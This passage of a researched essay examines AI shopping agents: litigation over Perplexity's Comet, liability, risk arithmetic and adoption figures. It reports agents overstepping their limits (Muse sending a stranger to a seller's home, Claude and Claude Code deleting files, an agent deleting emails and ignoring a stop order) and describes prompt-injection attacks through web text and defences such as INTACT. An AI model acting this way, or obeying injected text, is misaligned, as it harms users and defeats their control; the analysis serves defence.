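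On 4 August, the three judges unanimously lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The act punishes whoever accesses a computer, and in the court's view that was the user. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by itself mean that Perplexity's servers had accessed Amazon's. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason, even though that law defines access more broadly. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

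An earlier Ninth Circuit decision had seemed to favour Amazon. Power Ventures ran a website that brought people's social media accounts together on one page. In 2016, the court held it liable because it kept entering Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the accounts' owners had given permission. The court compared this to borrowing a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arriving at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can turn that person away despite the friend's permission. In 2026, the court treated Comet's case as different because its users reached Amazon through their own computers.

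That reasoning may not protect agents that run in the cloud. When Muse opens a page, the request comes from a computer that Meta provides, so a court could more easily find that Meta had accessed the store. Or it could decide that the user still controls the visit and is only renting the computer. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) points out that the Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to Comet and the evidence before it, and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

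Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin reports that in it Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The accusation could be important because the August ruling depended on how Comet's computers communicate with Amazon's. The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence it had seen, so different evidence could lead to a different result.

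The change to contract law follows a footnote in the ruling, which leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon's customers have accepted those terms, so Amazon could close the account of a customer who sends an agent. Suing Perplexity over the terms is harder, because Amazon would generally have to show that Perplexity had accepted them itself or had wrongfully caused customers to break them.

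### Whether a store may refuse a customer's agent

The argument for admitting agents is that customers should be able to use software to do what they can already do themselves or ask a relative to do. If software logs in to a customer's Amazon account, compares earbuds and buys a pair, the store still sells the same earbuds to the same person. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity told the appeals court that a victory for Amazon would let platforms use criminal laws to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and the American Civil Liberties Union were among the groups that supported Perplexity's appeal.

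The argument for the store is that a customer's permission covers only what belongs to the customer. Amazon owns the servers, pays for fraud and handles the complaints when an order goes wrong. Unlike a helpful relative, one program can act in millions of accounts, and a flaw in it could affect all of them on the same day. A store that couldn't exclude any customer's software would find it harder to keep out programs that buy up scarce goods or try stolen passwords.

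In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman says website owners need some power to fend off attacks but tend to claim more than they need. If every site could attach legal penalties to its rules on software, people might break the law without realising it. Goldman also recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, yet Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Amazon might similarly succeed against Perplexity without using the hacking laws.

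One such theory is trespass to chattels, or interfering with another person's movable property. It was the basis of *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, decided by a federal court in California in 2000. Bidder's Edge collected listings from more than a hundred auction sites so that people could search them together. Its software sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, at times around 1.5 per cent of the requests eBay received. The companies failed to agree on a licence, and when eBay blocked the software's network addresses, Bidder's Edge connected through other computers.

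Judge Ronald Whyte ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated programs to copy eBay's auction database. The extra load was small, but he reasoned that other companies would do the same if he allowed it, and that together they could slow or crash the site. He also rejected the argument that eBay had to accept the software because its site was open to the public. The servers were private property, and eBay could set conditions on their use.

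The case helps Amazon on the general question of whether a site's owner can refuse software that the public might find useful, but its facts are less helpful. Bidder's Edge used its own computers to copy listings into its own database, while Comet visits a store because a particular customer wants to buy something. If the earbuds purchase took 12 page loads, matching the traffic from Bidder's Edge would take more than 8,000 such purchases a day, and many of those customers would otherwise have loaded the pages themselves. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that this kind of trespass requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system, so an owner's objection is not enough. An agent that buys one pair of earbuds probably would not cause such harm, though agents that checked prices every few minutes for millions of users could.

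Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, which would help it trace fraud and limit excessive traffic but would also make them easy to block. Perplexity and Meta therefore have an incentive to keep their agents anonymous as long as stores can block them for any reason. A law could require agents to identify themselves but let stores block them only for specific reasons, such as fraud or heavy traffic. Regulators would then have to decide when a store's security concerns are genuine, which is difficult when the store sells advertising and has its own agent.

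## What can go wrong when software acts, and who answers for it

A store that admits an agent may also have to deal with the agent's mistakes. A bad recommendation does harm only if a person accepts it, for example by buying the product or watching the video, but an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it.

The average loss from a decision depends on how often the software chooses badly and on what happens next:

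$$\text{expected loss} = p \times (1 - c) \times (1 - u) \times L$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a bad choice, $c$ is the chance that a person or safeguard stops it in time, $u$ is the share of the loss the user can recover, and $L$ is the size of the loss.

Suppose a recommender and an agent each pick an unsuitable $500 flight 2 per cent of the time, and the airline gives no refunds. If travellers reject nine out of ten of the recommender's bad picks, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $500 = $1 per decision. If the agent books without asking, the expected loss is $10. An 80 per cent refund would reduce that loss to $2.

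A recommender can still do more harm in total than an agent, because it makes so many decisions. If a shop shows a poor product to a million people and one in 200 loses $20 by buying it, customers lose $100,000 in total, although few of them would think of it as a software failure. The harm can also be harder to notice. If recommenders change what people want, the change may take months, and no single recommendation would explain it, whereas a wrong flight booked by an agent soon shows up on a bank statement. The harm to one person can also be serious, for instance if a feed keeps showing a depressed teenager material about self-harm.

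### Autonomy, goal complexity and action space

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, relates an agent's risks to three properties. The shopping examples in this table are illustrations:

| Property | Meaning | What determines it | How it can increase harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much the agent does without direction from a person | Its settings, such as whether it asks before each action | A mistake goes further before anyone notices, so the agent might place ten wrong orders instead of one |
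| Goal complexity | How well it can pursue a broad goal by dividing it up and adapting its plan | The language model and its memory | "Plan my sister's wedding" leaves far more to guess, and more conditions to forget, than "buy these earbuds" |
| Action space | What it is able to do | Its tools and accounts | Losses become larger and harder to reverse once the agent can pay, delete or send |

Stein focuses on action space, because an agent's tools determine whether its errors can change anything outside the conversation. An agent that can only read and analyse might deceive its user, but it cannot transfer the user's money.

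A video feed already runs all day without anyone approving its rankings, and a recommender trained by reinforcement learning can plan over a whole session. But recommenders can do little more than choose what to show. Most of the new risk from agents therefore comes from the wider range of actions they can take.

Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an e-mail, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of estimated use. These figures are weak evidence about shopping, because people may not run the tools they download and 90 per cent of downloads were for software development. Most of the tools that take action support medium-stakes work, but Stein finds that use is growing fast in financial transactions, where the stakes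 can be high.

### Misread and exceeded instructions

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Muse agreed to a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and did not know anyone was coming.

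EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb, who was selling a keyboard, had given Muse a pickup address and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. But the permission covered a reply template that contained the address, so Muse did not need to ask. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

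David Singleton, a Meta executive, said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". That is consistent with Robb's complaint that the controls allowed too much. Robb says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer. But permission to send messages is hard to limit, because people use messages to make promises and appointments.

On 4 November 2026, while renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, Claude deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude got the files back only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Renumbering requires permission to change files, but Claude's access also let it delete them.

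Cross describes a larger deletion in September, when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was explicitly told to modify only a test copy of a project. Claude misjudged where the test copy ended because of a Windows link that made a folder stored in one place appear inside another. It deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. At these speeds, a stop button is of little use unless something else slows the agent down.

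An AI agent may act against a user's written instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recalls a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent, which had access to her real inbox, began deleting messages and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text, which the model could fail to follow, and apparently nothing in the software running the model blocked deletions she had not confirmed.

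Meta's own staff have also reported problems. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report on internal posts in which they wrote that Muse had read Signal chats and posted bank balances. Meta called the incidents isolated, which could be true, because individual reports show that a failure can happen but not how often. To estimate the rate, outsiders would also need to know how many tasks Muse had carried out.

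### Prompt injection

An agent can also go wrong by following instructions from someone other than its user. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. The harness can mark which part came from the user, but the model has only been trained to follow those marks, so a persuasive passage on the page can still influence what the agent does next.

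Browsers solve a similar problem by tracking where content comes from, so an advertiser's code on a news site cannot read the user's bank account in another tab. Iqbal explains that this separation disappears when an agent can read and act on both pages. The advertiser still cannot reach the account directly, but it may be able to get the agent to do so with the user's authority. Third-party content is also common. It appears on 92 per cent of web pages, and the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 third parties.

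Iqbal cites real cases in which text in Reddit posts and comments led agents to leak users' one-time login codes and credit card numbers. Developers train their models to resist such text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted it almost every time in *Magentic Marketplace*. But Iqbal quotes OpenAI as conceding that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

An attack that rarely works can still do a lot of damage. If 50,000 agents read a page with an attack that works 1 per cent of the time, it will succeed about 500 times. Vardanyan considers even a 1 per cent rate unacceptable for an agent with access to its user's bank, e-mail and employer's systems. He argues that developers should build specialised agents and put the limits in ordinary code, which text on a page cannot override. A shopping agent that cannot open the user's e-mail cannot leak a login code from it, but it also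 cannot fetch the code a store sends to confirm an order.

Iqbal's own defence, INTACT, is designed to limit what happens if an attacker persuades the model. The harness records who created each element of a page and what the element can do. It shows the model one element at a time, with a list of the steps planned so far, so the text of an advertisement cannot affect what the model does with the checkout button. The harness carries out a step only if the element allows it, and asks the user before acting on third-party content.

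Iqbal tested INTACT on copies of 1,091 real web pages with attacks added. The planner of a conventional agent was misled by 73.1 per cent of the attacks, and INTACT's by 12.8 per cent. The attacks that misled INTACT's planner could only produce a request for the user's consent. Planning one element at a time disrupted 3.7 per cent of tasks.

The protection then depends on whether users read the request. INTACT also relies on the website being honest, so it would not have stopped Comet from buying an Apple Watch at the fake Walmart store. Another approach is to label the untrusted parts of a page and restrict what the agent can do with them. According to Iqbal, one such defence stopped every attack in a test when all the labels were right, but with a single wrong label, 6 per cent of attacks succeeded.

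AI companies publish some of their safety results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model or product. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of the 30 agents in their index: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A result for the underlying model may not hold for an agent built on it, because the harness affects what the model reads and what it can do.

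### When many agents share one model

Suppose 1,000 agents are shopping at the same time and each has a 1 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. On average, ten will make it. How far the number can stray from ten depends on whether the mistakes are related. If $n$ agents each have a chance $p$ of making the mistake, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number $X$ that make it is:

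$$\text{Var}(X) = n\,p\,(1-p)\,\left[1 + (n-1)\,\rho\right]$$

If 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of making the same mistake, ten will make it on average. With no correlation between them, the standard deviation is about 3, so the number will rarely exceed 20. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. With a correlation of 1, either no agent makes the mistake or all 1,000 do. Each user's risk is the same in every case, but a store or a bank would have much more trouble with 1,000 identical errors in an hour than with ten.

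The conditions for correlated errors already exist. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Researchers have also observed shared changes in behaviour in experiments. For example, an update to Gemini changed which brands the model bought in the simulated ACES store.

Stein describes larger failures as "mostly theoretical", such as agents all withdrawing money from a bank at once or flooding government websites designed for people. Agents could cause a bank run only if many of them had access to bank accounts.

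Recommenders have a similar weakness, because an error in a platform's ranking system can reach every user. But the operator can correct the ranking in one place, while an error in a shared model could leave thousands of mistaken orders to correct with different companies. Staufer and colleagues mention that relying on a few models also helps evaluators, who can concentrate on testing those.

### Whether people read approval prompts

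The most common safeguard is to ask the user before a risky action. In the formula for expected loss, asking for approval raises $c$ only if the user notices when something is wrong.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Only 47.7 per cent of those surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. The paper also cites a 93 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a careful user would approve 95 requests out of 100 if 95 were harmless. Researchers can measure attention only if they know which requests a user should have refused.

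Yan did this in an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For another, a language model reviewed the actions. The remaining participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. For each kind, they chose whether the agent could always act, could never act, or had to ask first.

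The standing rules gave the weakest protection. The group that used them set 140 rules, four each, which implies 35 people. Together they faced 245 unrequested actions that the rules were supposed to stop, and 148 of them, about 60 per cent, got through. The differences Yan reports imply that about 46 per cent got through with automatic review, and about 40 per cent even when people approved each action.

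Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions themselves, and the other 15 went through under a rule that always allowed them. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. Participants had none of their own money or files at stake, so they might have been more careful in real life. But they supervised only 18 actions, and someone who has answered hundreds of prompts may pay less attention.

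*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files in actual use, and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt left out information users needed. For example, an agent might ask permission to run a setup script without showing which files the script would change.

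A prompt such as "Delete 412 files? You cannot undo this" would be easier to judge. Timing matters too. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to approving everything at the end. But more questions mean more work. Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between burdensome approvals and decisions made by a language model.

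### Permissions, undo and activity logs

Narrow permissions reduce $L$ even when no one is paying attention. A virtual card with a $200 limit caps the loss at $200 even if the user approves every prompt without reading it. A harness could let Claude edit Baude's files but not delete them, although a bad edit can also destroy a page of notes. Narrow permissions are easiest to set for money, because an amount is easy to check. They are harder to set for messages, because no simple limit separates a polite reply about a keyboard from an invitation to visit.

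Undo raises $u$ only for some actions. Dropbox could restore Baude's notes, but nobody could undo the disclosure of Robb's address to the buyer. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that a user can withdraw an agent's access to a credit card account but cannot take back the transactions it has already seen. Returning a purchase is also awkward. The design company Ergomania points out that agents have no standard way to identify themselves again to make a return, and that stores may treat the attempt as suspicious traffic.

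Activity logs help people find out what happened and claim their money back, though they do not prevent mistakes. Fortune (2026) describes a signed record for shopping that would identify the user, the agent and the task. The agent's maker would keep the user's original words and translate them into limits that other companies' systems could enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user would approve the translation before the agent started. If the agent later bought something, investigators could tell whether the translation was wrong or the agent had ignored it.

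Current products differ in how much they let users monitor and control them. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that can act without supervision had no documented way to do so. Ten provided detailed records of their actions. Four of the browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. According to the index, Comet continues without such approval once it has started.

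Developers publish even less about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information about the safety, testing and social effects of each of 30 agents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories.

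The index relies on public documents, and only a few developers sent substantive corrections, so a developer with an empty entry may still have done testing. The index also describes products as of the end of 2025, before Muse and Dots existed. But users also have to rely on public information to choose an agent, and most developers did not publish enough for them to compare agents' safety.

### What EU law requires of recommenders and agents

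The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 has specific rules for recommenders. Online platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations in plain language and, if they offer several ways of ranking, let users switch between them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a ranking that does not use a profile of the user. These larger platforms must assess and take steps to reduce the risks their recommenders create, for example to children and mental health. Small companies are exempt from most of these duties.

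These rules suit harm that builds up slowly across many people, because regulators can examine the ranking without proving that a particular video harmed a particular viewer. But they fit shopping agents poorly. The act defines a recommender system as something an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information in its own interface. That definition could cover an assistant that ranks products inside a marketplace, but probably not an agent such as Muse when it visits a store for its user, even if it narrows 50 products down to one.

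The EU's AI Act covers agents more directly, since they are AI systems, but its strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that does not include ordinary shopping. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to add the recommenders of very large social networks to the list, but the final act left them out. The act also bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, and requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. Under such a rule, the buyer of Robb's keyboard should have known that software was answering.

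The part of the act most relevant to correlated errors requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks that could spread widely. None of these duties determines who pays if an agent buys an unsuitable laptop.

Consumer law gives the buyer more practical help. In the EU, people can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so it does not matter whether the customer or the agent chose badly. The buyer may still have to pay for the return. The right does not cover hotel bookings for specific dates or air tickets, which makes mistakes more expensive in travel than in ordinary shopping.

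Another rule also assumes that a person is at the screen. A store must make sure that customers explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges them to pay, usually through the label on the order button. If it fails, the order does not bind the customer. But a store may label the button correctly and still receive an order from an agent whose user never saw the label. The 2011 directive behind the rule does not mention software that places orders for customers, so courts may have to decide whether authorising the agent counts as an acknowledgement.

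A newer EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, the directive could help that person, but it probably wouldn't cover the loss of a professor's lecture notes or the price of an unwanted flight.

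### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Responsibility is clearest when a business uses an agent to deal with its customers. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026 by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, states that businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that this holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* explains, but it applies existing consumer law. The CMA can fine businesses up to 10 per cent of their annual global turnover, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm.

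A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* defends this approach, arguing that the business chooses and monitors the chatbot, while customers cannot tell which of its promises the business has authorised.

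A store's assistant that places orders for customers is harder to classify, because the store runs it but it acts for the customer. In March 2026, the American retailer Target changed its terms to treat any order by its forthcoming shopping assistant as authorised by the customer. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that this applies even when the assistant makes a mistake, and that Target does not guarantee it "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". Under the argument from the Air Canada case, Target would bear the loss because it chose and deployed the assistant. In the EU, a customer could also challenge such a term as unfair. The customer might still be able to return the goods if they noticed the mistake in time.

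When the agent belongs to the customer, the store has usually done nothing wrong. It charged the right price and sent what the agent ordered. The CMA's guidance is for businesses, so it does not cover this case. Software is not a legal person, so the store cannot hold the agent liable and will normally expect the customer to pay. Whether the customer can recover the loss from the agent's maker depends largely on their contract, which the maker wrote.

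The customer may next ask the bank for a refund. In the EU, banks normally have to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but not ones that the customer authorised and later regretted. PYMNTS gives the example of an agent that gets its user's preferences wrong and buys a more expensive product. The customer might call the charge unauthorised, while the bank might call it valid.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) treats whether the agent stayed within the authority the customer gave it as the first question in such disputes. A customer who asks for their regular groceries every Sunday implicitly gives the agent some discretion, such as choosing another brand of milk when the usual one is sold out, while a customer who names an exact product gives it much less. Google's signed mandates could serve as evidence because they record both the instruction and the purchase.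 Suppose the mandate allows up to $250 for earbuds with noise cancelling, and the agent pays $240 for a pair without it. The price is within the limit, but the mandate would prove that the purchase did not follow the customer's instruction. A mandate would not help a customer who had only asked for "good earbuds".

Attacks make it harder to decide who should bear the loss. If text on a third party's page misleads an agent into buying something, the customer did not want the purchase and the store may be innocent, but the customer had authorised the agent that paid. The attacker ought to pay but may be impossible to find. A court could then ask who was best placed to prevent the loss. That might be the agent's maker if it left out an approval step, or the customer if they switched that step off.

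Insurers could cover some of these losses without waiting for a court to assign blame. An April article in Fortune (2026) describes a proposal called ARS, which would hold an agent provider's fee until someone had verified the work. Providers would have to post collateral before their agents could use customers' money. An insurer could also charge a premium and reimburse customers when an agent failed. For the agent that books unsuitable flights, the premium would need to be more than $10 per booking, so an unreliable agent would cost more to use. But to set the premium, the insurer would need to know the agent's failure rate, which most developers do not publish.

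## How far agents have taken over from recommenders

The first holiday sale since Meta and OpenAI launched Muse and Dots ran from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, 27 to 30 November 2026. Reports of that weekend seem to conflict. Adobe found that AI-generated traffic to US retail websites was 91 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). But Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture's marketing business, said agents made less than 1 per cent of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to Lichtenberg's *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (2026).

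Both can be right, because they measure different things.

### Visits, influenced sales and orders

An AI-referred visit happens when a person clicks through to a store from an AI assistant. An AI-influenced sale is a purchase in which AI played any part. An agent-placed order is one that the agent completes itself. The table shows how each measure would treat someone who wants a television:

| What happens | AI-referred visit | AI-influenced sale | Agent-placed order |
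|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot suggests a television, and the shopper clicks through but buys nothing | Yes | No | No |
| The shopper clicks through and buys it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The store's own assistant suggests it, and the shopper buys it | No | Yes | No |
| An agent finds the television and pays for it | No | Yes | Yes |

Visits have grown quickly from a low level. Adobe's figure for 2026 was also 1,373 per cent above its figure for 2024, which implies that AI traffic grew almost eightfold in the first of those two years and less than twofold in the second. But Wahba cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain, which found in November 2026 that AI assistants still accounted for less than 1 per cent of retailers' web traffic.

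Some companies count visits made by the agents themselves, which are an even weaker measure of purchases. An agent that compares prices at ten stores makes ten visits and places at most one order. In *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that traffic from shopping agents on one company's platform rose fourfold in a month. During Black Week in 2025, the security company HUMAN Security found that 83.3 per cent of the agent activity it saw was on product and search pages. Attempts to check out or pay made up just over 2 per cent of agent traffic.

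The largest figures by far are for sales that AI influenced. Before the 2026 sale, the software company Salesforce predicted that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in worldwide spending over the week, or 21 per cent. A year earlier, it had predicted $73 billion, which turned out to be 22 per cent of actual spending. The predicted share hardly changed, even though agents placed almost no orders in the first year and several companies had shopping agents on the market by the second. This measure is therefore a poor guide to how much agents are buying.

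In most AI-influenced sales, the AI still only recommends products. A chatbot that names three televisions and leaves the choice to the shopper is a recommender, and if it takes business from a store's ranked pages, one recommender has replaced another. PYMNTS's *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (2026) reports that nearly 50 million US adults now begin their product research with AI, and that AI changed at least one purchase decision for 83 per cent of the shoppers who used it for research. These people may be using store recommenders less, but they are still choosing from suggestions.

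### What Forter counted

The most detailed figures on orders placed by agents come from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that from 26 to 30 November, agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network as in the previous year's peak season. Meta's Muse placed 53 per cent of the agent orders in the week to 29 November, xAI's Grok 19 per cent and ChatGPT 18 per cent.

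In that week, agents placed 80 per cent of their orders through stores' own pages, which they can do without the stores' cooperation, and 20 per cent through commerce protocols. In the week of 7 September, when Muse had only just launched, they placed 15 per cent through stores' own pages. Protocol orders also grew, though much more slowly than store-page orders, because total agent orders had risen about sixteenfold since the start of September. If 100 weekly orders became 1,600, protocol orders rose from 85 to 320 and store-page orders from 15 to 1,280. These figures are approximate because the weeks do not match exactly.

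The average agent order during the season was $218, compared with $98 for orders people placed directly. Travel raises the agents' average, since a typical travel order cost $509 over the autumn. But agents also spent an average of $249 on physical goods.

### Why a 197-fold rise says little

Large growth figures can reflect a very small starting point. PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that in June an executive at the payments company Adyen described the industry as "barely off zero". Forter recorded an 18,510 per cent rise in agent traffic in a single day, just after ChatGPT Agent launched, according to Biometric Update's *Forter introduces new identity monitoring capabilities for agentic commerce*.

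To judge how far agents have got, one needs their share of all orders. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts it at about one in 6,150, or 0.016 per cent. Suppose that share also held on Forter's network, where total sales grew by 19 per cent. If the number of orders grew at the same rate, the share a year earlier would have been:

$$\frac{1}{6{,}150} \times \frac{1.19}{197} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}018{,}000}$$

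Agents' share of orders would have risen from one in a million to one in 6,150. Another 197-fold rise would bring it to about 3 per cent, if total orders stayed the same. Oteh said agents could reach 10 per cent next year, which would take a 615-fold rise from Manic's figure.

The choice of starting date also matters, because growth from such a small base can produce almost any multiple. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that agent spending through the payment company Stripe reached 115 times its level on 1 September, a week before Muse launched. Forter's comparison also begins in the first week of September, but its multiple is 16. The two companies have different customers, and Stripe measures money while Forter counts orders.

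Stripe reported that its systems handled $20 million in agent orders over the four days, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025, or about one dollar in 2,000. Manic's figure of one order in 6,150 works out to a similar share, about one dollar in 2,800, after adjusting for the larger size of agent orders ($218 instead of $98). For scale, Americans spent $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday alone, or about $20 million every two minutes, as Revell reports in *Cyber Monday online shopping hits record $15.6B* (2026).

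These counts probably miss some orders, since stores cannot always tell an agent from its owner. But agents' true share of spending would reach 1 per cent only if Stripe were missing about 19 of every 20 dollars agents spent. The share is also low partly because Amazon was blocking Muse throughout the sale, so it underestimates how much shoppers would delegate if every store admitted their agents.

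Forter has an interest in making agents look important, because it sells stores tools for managing agent traffic. It follows its figures with advice not to block agents along with other bots. Under the question of how many orders agents place, it gives only the multiple of 197, not the number of orders. These are good reasons not to rely on the multiple, but weaker reasons to doubt the breakdown by agent, since Forter would gain little from overstating Muse's share compared with Grok's.

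### Visa's forecast and shoppers' trust

In December 2025, Visa forecast that millions of consumers would be buying through agents by the next holiday season, and called 2025 "the final year consumers shop and checkout alone". By then, Visa and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases through agents, all under controlled conditions.

The second statement was clearly wrong, since people still placed almost every order themselves a year later. The forecast of millions is harder to check because Visa did not say how it would count them. Stripe's $20 million would pay for about 92,000 orders at Forter's average of $218, so at most about that many people bought through agents on Stripe's systems that weekend. For the weekend's total to reach even two million, other payment companies would need to have handled more than 20 times as many buyers as Stripe. Visa's forecast covers a longer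 period, which may include people who tried an agent once in October, but the available figures suggest it was too high.

Visa was right about the direction. Spending through agents on Stripe was 95 per cent higher on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, and the number of people buying through agents was 49 per cent higher. Most sellers' sales rise that day, so this doesn't show that agents gained share. Of the people who bought through agents during the sale, 41 per cent were doing so for the first time, so 59 per cent had done so before. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" and said its users seemed to like it.

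The usual explanation for the low numbers is a lack of trust. In a survey that Visa paid for and published (Visa, 2026), 23 per cent of US consumers said they trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, and 61 per cent said they would trust Visa to handle agents' transactions. The second figure supports Visa's sales pitch. The interviews took place in May, before Muse existed.

Lack of trust cannot be the whole explanation, though. If the 23 per cent who trusted AI with payments had each delegated one order in a hundred, agents would have placed about one order in 435, which is 14 times Manic's figure. Some of those people may not have had a suitable agent, may shop mainly at stores that block agents, or may like shopping. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director whom Landymore quotes, said agents can solve shopping, "but it's not really a problem to be solved". Unreliability may also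 put people off, since the models in Visa's own test failed more than four in ten runs.

### Agents outside shopping

People use agents far more for office work and programming than for buying things. The rise in action tools that Stein found, for example, mainly reflects software development, which accounts for 67 per cent of the published tools and an even larger share of downloads. The rise came largely from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

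Stein had download figures for only about a quarter of the tools, but argues that downloads can be an early sign of wider use. For example, someone published an unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added its own version four months after that tool appeared, and OpenAI after eight. But a rise in action tools is a change in what agents do. It does not show that people had stopped using recommenders, since recommenders never did tasks such as editing code.

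Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured use more directly. They analysed data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, up to June 2026. The number of people using it each week had grown more than fivefold since January. The table compares its use with that of ChatGPT over 28 days:

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of the text generated |
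|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The two columns give very different impressions of how far Codex has spread. Among individuals, fewer than one user in 100 used Codex, but they generated about a sixth of the text, because an agent working through a long task produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question. A company could therefore make it seem that agents had taken over, or that they hadn't, by choosing whether to quote the share of text or the share of users.

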